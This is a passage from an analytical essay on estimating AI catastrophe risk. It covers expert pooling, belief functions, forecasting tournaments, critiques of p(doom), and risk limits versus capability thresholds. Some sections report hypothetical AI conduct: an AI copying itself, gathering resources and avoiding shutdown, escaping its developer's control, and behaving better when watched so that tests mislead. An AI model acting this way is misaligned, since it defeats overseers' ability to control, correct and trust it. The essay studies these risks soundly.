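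Cooke and colleagues used a harder test on 49 studies with 530 experts. They set the experts' weights using about 80% of the test questions in each study, scored the combined forecast on the rest, and repeated this for different splits. Performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least that lopsided would be about 1 in 5.6 million. The advantage came from narrower ranges. On statistical accuracy alone, performance weighting did slightly worse, averaging 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weighting. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5.

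Experts on the same panel differ in performance by more than chance would explain. When the team shuffled the answers at random among the experts on each panel, the differences were much smaller than in the real panels. So a decision-maker shouldn't always treat the whole spread of expert estimates as a measure of uncertainty, because some of it comes from people who are reliably worse at judging what they know.

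The largest improvement in the middle estimates came from combining the experts' full ranges instead of averaging their middle values, which can be done without weights. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200, but the average of the experts' middle values was 533. Combining their full ranges and taking the middle of the result gave a figure close to 200, with or without performance weights. Across all the studies, averaging the middle values produced errors typically 1.46 times as large as combining the full ranges with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights. Performance weights therefore improved on equal weights by only about 13%.

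Analysts could use the same approach for quantities such as the date when AI can do a given job. Using it to weight people's p(doom) is harder, because they would need test questions where doing well indicates good judgment about catastrophe.

Some existing short-range questions might help show whose forecasts to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey with about half its questions on AI benchmarks and the rest on matters such as cyberattacks, loss of control, company revenue and public opinion. But people who disagree about extinction often give similar answers to short-range questions, so these questions may not separate them. Even when their answers differ, it isn't clear what the results imply about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035,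 and experts expected it in 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal level in July 2025, earlier than either group expected. The experts were closer, which is some reason to trust them more about the speed of AI progress, but much less reason to trust them more about whether a very capable AI would kill everyone.

### Belief and plausibility

Lohn suggests separating the evidence for a catastrophe from the evidence against it, which a single probability combines. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The accusation supports 80% belief in his guilt. It gives no support to his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still have named the right man, so the remaining 20% is ignorance.

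An expert's view then becomes three numbers that add up to one: certainty that catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). Belief in catastrophe is C, and its plausibility is C + I, which is everything the evidence against catastrophe hasn't ruled out. For the die with three hidden faces, the numbers are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, so belief in a star is 1/6 and its plausibility is 4/6.

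Take two experts who put catastrophe at 15% and 20%. Suppose first that they have no ignorance, so the remaining 85% and 80% are certainty that there will be no catastrophe. Multiplying their numbers gives three results:

- both support catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- both support no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- they conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales what is left, so belief in catastrophe becomes 0.03/(1 − 0.29), or 4.2%. Plausibility is also 4.2% because no ignorance remains. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so belief stays at 3% and plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29, or 32%.

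Yager's rule therefore turns disagreement into uncertainty, as the argument from expert disagreement recommends. Dempster's rule instead produces a single confident estimate, lower than either expert's.

The results also depend on how the analyst interprets the 85% and 80%. The experts may have some reason to expect catastrophe and no evidence against it, in which case the remaining 15% and 20% represent ignorance. Or the analyst may treat each expert as only 30% reliable, which reduces both experts' certainty and assigns 70% of each view to ignorance.

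| What the 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts who are 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts who are 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
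| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts who are 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

Two experts who nearly agree can produce a belief anywhere from 3% to 32% and a plausibility anywhere from 4.2% to 100%. The method is more useful for asking experts what they mean than for calculating an answer from probabilities they have already given.

### Why independence matters

Dempster's and Yager's rules both treat the experts as independent sources of evidence. Bayes' theorem also gives 4.2% for two independent experts who both started at 50%. An expert who started there and now estimates 15% or 20% has found evidence against catastrophe, and two such findings together are stronger evidence than one.

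Few people would choose 50% as the starting probability of human extinction. If both experts started at 5%, their estimates of 15% and 20% mean that each found evidence for catastrophe, and combining independent evidence raises the estimate to 46%. If they started at 1%, the combined estimate is 81%. The same two estimates can therefore yield 4.2% or 81%, depending on the experts' starting probability, which nobody asked them for.

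Treating copies of one opinion as independent makes this worse. If ten people read the same article and all arrive at 15%, Dempster's rule gives a probability of catastrophe of about 3 in 100 million if none of them assigns any weight to ignorance. Logarithmic pooling leaves it at 15%, which is why Lohn recommends that method for experts who have interpreted the same evidence differently.

Lohn acknowledges the method's limits. No combination rule is best in every case, the rules can give strange results, and Lohn calls their variety "an important shortcoming." Suppose one expert is 99% sure that AI will go well, another is 99% sure that it will cause extinction, and both give 1% to permanent disempowerment. Dempster's rule keeps only the outcome both consider possible, so disempowerment comes out as certain. Lohn adds that belief and plausibility are still attempts to quantify something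 unknowable, and that they may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them. They may be more accurate if it is easier to judge an expert's reliability than the truth of what the expert says. Either way, Lohn's main aim is clearer communication.

The method shows how people can disagree about the probability of catastrophe while agreeing on the evidence for it. Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N), where C is the evidence for catastrophe and N is the evidence against it, and leaves ignorance out. A skeptic with C = 0.0005 and N = 0.4995 gets a probability of 0.1%. A concerned person with the same C but N = 0.0015 gets 25%. The skeptic sees a substantial case against catastrophe, while the concerned person sees almost none and admits to knowing very little. Someone would have to ask the people involved to learn whether real disagreements are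 like this.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought 22 people together for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to work out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results. The 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The organizers expected them to put the chance above 10%, and found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

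The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. AI permanently ruling over billions of people would not count unless the economy also collapsed.

The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned participants spent a median of 31. They debated online and in one-on-one video calls, where each person had to summarize the other's views. They also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. The organizers chose 33 of about 250 ideas for quick forecasts and developed a few of those into longer ones.

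| | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

Measured in odds, the gap between the two groups' medians shrank from a factor of 333 to a factor of 208. Little of this small change came from persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited how governments and the public reacted to AI that spring, soon after the release of GPT-4. At the end, every concerned participant still gave a higher estimate than any skeptic.

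The skeptics argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing every human is very hard, and that the case for the risk rests on theory with little evidence. They also expected people to solve many of the problems in time. The concerned participants replied that survival would require many things to go right. They thought history is a poor guide to an unprecedented technology, that an AI with almost any goal might seek power, and that competition would make companies careless.

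Each side could state most of the other's case, so simple misunderstanding probably doesn't explain their disagreement. But the skeptics' summary of the concerned view left out one notable argument, that survival needs many things to go right, as a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* pointed out.

The two groups also gave similar odds that powerful AI was coming. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They differed over what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics thought robotics would lag, some important tasks would still need people, and societies might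 choose not to deploy the most powerful systems.

When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or widespread misery, the medians were 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group. The concerned group expected most of this risk before 2100, while the skeptics spread it over the centuries. Part of the gap in p(doom) is therefore a disagreement about timing and severity. But the median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100 was still 1% for the skeptics and 32% for the concerned group, so the question's strict definition explains only some of the gap.

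One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. For a typical pair from opposite sides, learning the answer would be expected to reduce their disagreement by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

The organizers chose these people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between them isn't representative of the field. More importantly, the gap remained after eight weeks of well-organized argument.

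### Error, different starting points or missing evidence

If experts disagree because each has seen only part of the evidence, the spread of their estimates is a reasonable measure of how much they collectively don't know. But they may have seen the same evidence, in which case the spread may reflect differences in bias or temperament instead.

The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start with the same probabilities must have identical current estimates if those estimates and everyone's rationality are common knowledge among them. People who still disagree after comparing estimates must therefore have started from different probabilities, be less than perfectly rational, or doubt that the others are rational or sincere. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical starting points is especially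 doubtful in practice.

The 2022 tournament gives some support to the charge of irrationality. Participants had four months to discuss the questions and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side moved the other much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if participants were updating on evidence by Bayes' theorem, but less so if they were looking to confirm their views on questions where they would not soon be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were. This fits motivated reasoning, but also a sincere belief that the danger will arrive late.

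Experts outside AI can be stubborn too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scientists who had worked with their opponents reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and about 41% said it was complicated.

Missing information probably explains part of the disagreement outside these projects. A survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that those least familiar with AI safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so the survey doesn't show that reading changes minds. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration read a great deal and barely changed their estimates.

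Different starting assumptions seem to explain more of the disagreement. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used language models to break down arguments about AI risk on the Lex Friedman Podcast. It found no significant disagreement about moral values, and traced the dispute over existential risk to different beliefs about cause and effect, especially whether people can design a complex system's behavior or whether it emerges unplanned. Rosenberg and colleagues similarly found that the skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions that often followed when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on a new continent.

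A decision-maker can accept all of this and still use the spread of expert estimates to measure uncertainty. If one group is making an error, or the experts began with different assumptions, and nobody can show who is right, the outsider is left uncertain. In Pearl's example, the dishonest gambler may know which coin is in play, but the person deciding whether to bet is still uncertain.

This reply fails once somebody can identify the error. An estimate of 1 in 100 billion for extinction by 2100 requires more confidence in an argument than anyone could justify, and giving it equal weight widens the spread without making it more informative. With Cooke's test questions, a rule agreed in advance removes such estimates. Without the test questions, the decision-maker has to judge the arguments and may discard whichever estimates are inconvenient, as NASA's managers did.

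The spread of estimates also can't show how quickly research will reduce the uncertainty. The 22 participants considered how their estimates of the risk would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten said their estimates would rise, eight said they would fall and four said they would stay the same. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was near. External Bayesianity is little help here because it applies only when everyone agrees on what the new evidence means. A government that funds research hoping to bring the experts closer to agreement should first ask them, as this project did, which results would change their minds and in which direction.

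## The case against comparing a single probability with a tolerance limit

A decision-maker who widens a range or pools experts' estimates still has to compare a probability of AI catastrophe with a tolerance limit. Some critics reject this comparison. They argue that nobody can estimate the probability well enough, and that comparing a probability with a limit is a poor way to decide even when the estimate is reliable. People often conflate these two objections.

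Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose good hospital data show that an operation kills 2% of patients, while the disease kills 10% of those who don't have the operation. A surgeon with a tolerance limit of 1% would refuse to operate, and more patients would die because the surgeon ignored the risk of the alternative. In other cases a very rough estimate is enough. Someone who will cross a bridge only if its chance of collapse is below one in a million doesn't need to know whether the chance is 1% or 30%.

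### Three ways to justify a number

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways: by counting similar past cases, by deducing it from a model of how the world works, or by appealing to the forecaster's own judgment.

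Car insurers estimate a driver's risk by counting past cases. A different set of accident records might change the estimate by 20%, but it would still be accurate enough for their purposes. The probability of a political event is harder to estimate because analysts have to choose what to compare the event with. In 2015 a Greek exit from the eurozone could have counted as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. People have suggested comparing extinction caused by AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from these about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that the three kinds of estimate differ only in degree, since no event has a single correct comparison group.

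Astronomers can partly deduce the risk from asteroids. They estimate how often large impacts happen from thousands of observed small ones, and data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable model of technical progress and government, which are the unknowns about AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the brain. Even if they are right, their estimate has no bearing on whether people would stay in control.

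The remaining basis for an estimate is judgment, which still needs evidence. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found mostly speculation. One idea was that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Another was that AI might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

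### Can a track record show whom to trust?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't stand in for reasons when the risks are very small, because no realistic record could reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates them. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They estimate that it would then take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster scored better under the logarithmic rule, which uses the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. It would take about a trillion under the Brier score, which uses the squared error.

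These huge numbers depend on a detail of the example. The two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the questions swamps the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only where the true probability is below 1%, and most of the luck cancels. Let ε be the 1% floor. Under the logarithmic rule, the first forecaster's average advantage per question is about ε²/4, and the variance of that advantage is also about ε²/4. The number of questions needed is then

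N ≈ 1.645² × (ε²/4) / (ε²/4)² ≈ 11/ε²,

or about 110,000. The Brier score needs about 80,000. Only about 1,100 of the 110,000 questions would concern events with a probability below 1%, so a tournament consisting entirely of such events could do the job with roughly that many.

It takes fewer events to tell two forecasters apart when their estimates differ more. Suppose one person gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance, another gives each a one-in-a-million chance, and none of them happens. If the first person were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that result. But nobody has 300 events that resemble AI catastrophe. The main problem with track records is again the lack of comparable cases, and the difficulty of scoring rare events matters less than the thought experiment suggests.

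Forecasters can build a partial track record by predicting smaller disasters, because people will be able to check those forecasts. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. It uses AI forecasters to estimate the chance that AI will cause harms ranging from a thousand deaths, or a billion pounds in losses, to the death of a tenth of humanity. They put the chance of the largest harm below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. A good record on smaller harms would be some reason to trust the same forecasters about larger ones, though an accident that kills a thousand people may have little in common with the loss of human control.

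### What a government may do with a guess

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that a forecaster's unexplained 10% is such a belief. If a government stopped companies from releasing AI models openly, for example, it would owe the people who benefit from open models a better explanation than such a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to these forecasts as research or as a help to private companies.

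Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that officials will misuse the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would apply that label only to someone whose number was about a thousand times lower. An official who uses the number in a formal calculation may instead overreact, because when billions of lives are at stake, even a 1% risk seems to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on development and choose policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

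Defenders of forecasting answer that "negligible" is also an estimate, only a less clear one, and that probabilities for one-off events can be useful. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. They had raised it to 70% by February 11, and Russia invaded on February 24. This example doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that one-off events can have probabilities. Wars have many precedents, and the forecasters learned the outcome within about ten weeks.

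Numbers can also expose inconsistent beliefs. Suppose a skeptic puts AI catastrophe at one in a million, and gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. The skeptic says that such an attack would raise the estimate to one in a thousand. If X is the catastrophe and E is the attack, then

P(X) ≥ P(X | E) P(E) = 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001.

The skeptic's current estimate must therefore be at least 1 in 100,000, ten times what the skeptic claimed. We can find this mistake without knowing the true probability or having a tolerance limit.

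A reader commenting on the essay raised a more serious problem. If the estimates are too unreliable to show that restrictions are needed, they can't show that restrictions are unnecessary either. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. The reader agreed that governments should favor policies that help if the risk is low, but thought those policies should also work if it is high.

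In a footnote to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict freedom. This is a reasonable political position, but it doesn't follow from the unreliability of forecasts. Someone who puts the burden on companies that expose other people to danger could agree that the forecasts are unreliable and still support a ban.

### When a good number still misleads

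Harford, an economist and newspaper columnist, has a different objection to p(doom): he questions what the forecasts are for. He thinks people often make them as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation. Even a sincere and accurate forecast may not help anyone make a decision. He recalls a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. They could have forecast total demand exactly and still failed, because they hadn't asked whether people would do their computing on mainframes or on laptops and game consoles.

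Two officials who both put AI catastrophe at 10% need different safeguards if one expects terrorists to make a virus with AI's help and the other expects an AI system to escape its developer's control. Harford doubts that swapping numbers is a good way to start a conversation about such differences. *In partial defence of p(doom)* argues that the number is a good opening because it makes people ask for the reasons behind it, and that it hardly needs to be well calibrated for this purpose. The essay also concedes that people mean different things by p(doom) and copy one another's estimates. Neither Harford nor the essay defends comparing the number with a tolerance limit.

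Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that a p(doom) usually includes a guess about what people will do to prevent the catastrophe. Suppose astronomers were certain that they could deflect any dangerous asteroid. The chance of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, and a government that compared it with a tolerance limit might cut the budget for deflecting asteroids. Analysts can avoid this mistake by calculating the asteroid risk without any defenses. That is hard for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable partly in order to sell them, and nobody can say what AI development without any safety work would look like.

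What a decision-maker needs is the difference that an action makes:

P(X | act) − P(X | do not act).

A company might believe that the chance of catastrophe is 3% if it keeps developing AI and 4% if it pauses and less careful rivals take the lead. A 1% limit would rule out both options. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a similar argument to explain why the company will not promise to follow its own industry-wide recommendations regardless of what rivals do. The reasoning is valid if the numbers are right, but it is also very convenient for the company, and the 3% and 4% are at least as hard to estimate as any other p(doom).

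### Using the number beside other evidence

Engineers faced the same question once they had risk assessments for reactors and spacecraft. In *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, Apostolakis (2003) defends the approach of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose decisions are "risk-informed, not risk-based."

The older safety methods, which don't require anyone to calculate a probability, mostly remain in use. Engineers assume that a component has failed and work out what would happen. If the result is unacceptable, they add a backup or widen the margin between the machine's normal operating point and its breaking point. The NRC first issued guidance on using risk assessments in its decisions in 1998, 23 years after the Reactor Safety Study.

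Apostolakis values risk assessments mainly for finding and ranking the ways a system can fail. Engineers had used an older method to list 313 possible failures in the Space Shuttle's auxiliary power units, and had marked 106 as critical. An early risk assessment found that 20 failures accounted for 99% of the calculated chance of losing the vehicle or its crew. Two of the 20 weren't on the critical list. The ranking could be useful even if the total probability was wrong by a factor of ten, as long as the errors affected most of the failures similarly. At Tooele, an American plant for burning chemical weapons, analysts found that vapor could collect and ignite in a furnace airlock. Engineers added a vent while the plant was still under construction.

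Apostolakis lists several things that risk assessments cover badly or not at all: crew mistakes during an accident, an organization's attitude to safety, design and manufacturing errors, and software. He praises analysts for not giving software a failure rate based on dubious assumptions, and says that engineers should instead test it extensively and use several different programs. An AI model is almost entirely software, which these analysts declined to quantify.

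Engineers in aviation and several other industries still routinely compare risk estimates with numerical limits. A limit can force an organization to act. Apostolakis complains that NASA did "very little, if anything" with its risk numbers and had no guidelines on which numbers were acceptable. If NASA had been required to stop flying when its engineers put the risk at 1 in 100, its managers would have found that estimate harder to ignore, although they might have pressed the engineers for a lower one.

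### What AI has in place of design rules and backups

The advice to use a probability beside other evidence is only as good as the other evidence. For AI, some of it is missing.

AI companies use layers of protection. In October 2024, Anthropic described four that it planned for its models: control over who gets access, automatic filters that screen requests and answers in real time, slower, more thorough monitoring, and a procedure for finding and blocking new ways around the safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, described a similar approach that runs from closed test environments during research to protections against misuse after release. But layers can fail together, as Fukushima's generators did. If developers train several filters on similar examples, one new trick may get past all of them.

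AI safety has no good counterpart yet to the engineer's safety margin. An engineer can load a beam until it breaks, then design a bridge whose beams carry much less. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer" in its tests to allow for growth in its models. In 2024 the company reported that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence and that it had relied on rough estimates.

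AI also has no agreed set of design rules. A plant that meets its engineering requirements counts as acceptably safe, even if nobody has calculated the risk. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in advance which safeguards will make more advanced models safe, so it asks developers for a "strong argument" instead. OpenAI wants developers to write something similar before they continue training any leading model by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk of the kind other dangerous industries use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expresses doubt that they can easily be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

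Apostolakis thinks that nobody should act on a risk assessment until independent experts have reviewed it. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one. The company adds that no well-established organizations or procedures exist for such reviews. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could do more to help create them, and that until they exist the company will effectively be assessing its own work.

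A further problem with testing AI is that an advanced system, unlike a valve in a reactor or rocket, might behave better because it is being watched. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI) draws this contrast with mature fields, where the system under assessment cannot undermine the assessment. Engineering has no standard practice for this problem that AI developers could borrow.

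### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, such as the ability to give useful help to someone making a biological weapon, to decide whether to train or release a model. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend that companies continue to rely mainly on capability thresholds, but first set an explicit limit on acceptable risk and use that limit to help choose the thresholds.

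To link the two, the company needs a model of how an ability leads to harm. For attacks by people using AI, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks of a certain kind each year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $10 million. The expected loss is $500 million a year. If a regulator will accept another $100 million a year, and AI changes only the chance of success, that chance can rise to 6%. The company estimates what score a model that helped criminals this much would get on its tests, and sets the threshold at that score. Its staff then compare each model's score with the threshold instead of making a new estimate of harm.

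However, the answer is sensitive to the assumptions. If AI also makes attacks cheaper and attempts rise by 20%, the loss reaches $600 million with no increase in the chance of success, so the threshold would be too high.

Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in setting the risk limit first. A company can apply the same standard to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it can't easily decide after seeing an estimate that the estimate is acceptable. But a fixed limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and people disagree deeply about how to weigh lives against benefits. The biggest obstacle is that estimates of AI risk are still poor. Koessler and colleagues therefore say that risk limits should inform decisions, including the choice of capability thresholds, but not determine them. They would give the limits more influence if the estimates improve. They also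 warn about judging each company's risk against what its rivals are expected to do, since every company could then use its rivals' recklessness to justify its own.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, takes a similar view in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). It calls capability thresholds an "effective compromise" between risk limits, which are hard to apply, and limits on the computing power used in training, which are easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. The Forum accepts that capability thresholds can fail to account for how people will actually use a system. The main difference is that Koessler and colleagues want companies to start experimenting with risk limits now, while the Forum mostly wants to wait until estimates are better. The limits would apply to the Forum's own members, which may partly explain why it is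 willing to wait.

Anterola and colleagues show how far companies could get today in turning a risk limit into a capability threshold. For cyberattacks they could complete the calculation, but many of the inputs were their own illustrative guesses. Even the starting point is uncertain. One estimate of the world's yearly losses from cybercrime is $500 billion, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons they found too little evidence to propose any number. For AI that automates AI research, which could make loss of control more likely, they stopped using expected harm and based the threshold on how fast AI is improving. The method therefore works worst for loss of control, the danger behind many of the highest p(doom) estimates.

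### The probability hidden in a threshold

SaferAI, an organization that rates AI companies' risk management, objects that setting capability thresholds still requires judgments about probability. In *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, its staff describe a conversation they often have. One person says a company's safeguards are too weak for a model at a certain threshold, because a particular kind of attack could kill over a million people. The other puts the chance of such an attack at about 5% and considers that acceptable. Their disagreement about safeguards is really about how likely a disaster is and how much risk to accept. A company that sets a threshold without discussing either has still made both judgments, but has given outsiders nothing specific to challenge.

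The companies' documents support the complaint. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores it 10% on quantifying its risk tolerance, because it does not state what probability of such harm is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that capability thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often leave out the circumstances that affect its likelihood. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that the thresholds in use in September 2026 were still largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

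Koessler and colleagues can accept the objection, since their proposal makes the hidden judgment explicit. They would add that a company can measure a model's capabilities more reliably than it can estimate the resulting harm. SaferAI also recommends turning a stated risk tolerance into capability thresholds, so the two sides differ mostly on how much to rely on risk estimates now. SaferAI points out that early nuclear risk estimates were poor too, and improved because analysts published their methods and outsiders criticized them.

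Another reply is that less precision is needed, because a threshold usually commits a company only to the view that the risk is above some level. Suppose a safeguard halves the risk of a disaster and costs 0.2% of the loss that the disaster would cause. It is worth having if the probability of the disaster is above 0.4%. Someone who estimates 1% and someone who estimates 50% can both support it without agreeing on a number. Someone who estimates 0.01% will still object, and a more expensive safeguard will lose some supporters.

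Companies have also found it hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its preset levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated." Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Some cases are clearer. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards.

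Unclear results let a company choose the convenient answer, just as uncertain probabilities do. Williams and Freund report that under Anthropic's old policy, crossing a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. When it was unsure about the threshold for biological weapons, Anthropic introduced the safeguards anyway, at a cost it considered reasonable. It expected that a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards for later thresholds. Before reaching those thresholds, it rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to pause.

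## Whether shared assumptions make the spread of estimates too narrow

Anyone who sets a risk limit or a capability threshold relies on experts' judgments about the danger, so it matters whether the experts could all be wrong in the same way. They could be, even though their estimates of AI catastrophe run from under 1% to above 90%, because a shared mistake can move every estimate in the same direction and leave them just as far apart.

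Suppose someone who reasoned perfectly from all the current evidence would put the risk at 1%. Three experts have read the same misleading paper, which makes their odds ten times too high. One is also unusually alarmed, which multiplies that expert's odds by another ten, and another is unusually calm, which divides that expert's odds by ten. The calm expert's estimate is 1%, the alarmed expert's is 50%, and the third expert's is 9%.

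Now suppose the perfect reasoner would say 50%, and the paper makes everyone's odds ten times too low. With the same personal quirks, the experts again say 1%, 9% and 50%. Nobody could tell from these estimates whether the paper had skewed them, or in which direction.

In both cases the right answer lies at the edge of the experts' range. The actual range of p(doom) estimates is so wide that it probably contains the right answer too. A shared mistake does harm by shifting the median and every pooled figure, the numbers people quote and act on.

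### The shared-error model

Statisticians describe this situation by splitting each expert's error in two. On the log-odds scale,

xᵢ = t + s + eᵢ,

where xᵢ is the estimate of expert i, t is the perfect reasoner's estimate, s is the error that all the experts share and eᵢ is the expert's personal error. The correlation between two experts' errors, r, is the shared part of the total variance:

r = Var(s) / [Var(s) + Var(e)].

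*Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024), which uses a standard model of this kind, attributes the correlation to common sources of information or similar methods.

Subtracting one expert's estimate from another's removes both t and s, so the spread between experts reflects only their personal errors. If v is the standard deviation of the estimates, the typical error of a single estimate is

v / √(1 − r).

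That is 1.4 times the visible spread when r is 0.5, and 3.2 times when r is 0.9.

Averaging cancels most of the personal error but none of the shared error. As Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, shows, N equally good experts are worth

N / [1 + (N − 1) r]

independent ones. A panel of 100 with r = 0.5 is worth about two people. Adding members hardly helps, because the formula approaches 1/r as N grows. The typical error of the panel's average is v√(r/(1 − r) + 1/N).

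| Correlation between errors (r) | Error of one estimate, in multiples of the spread | Error of the average of 100 estimates, in multiples of the spread | Independent experts the 100 are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.35 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.66 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
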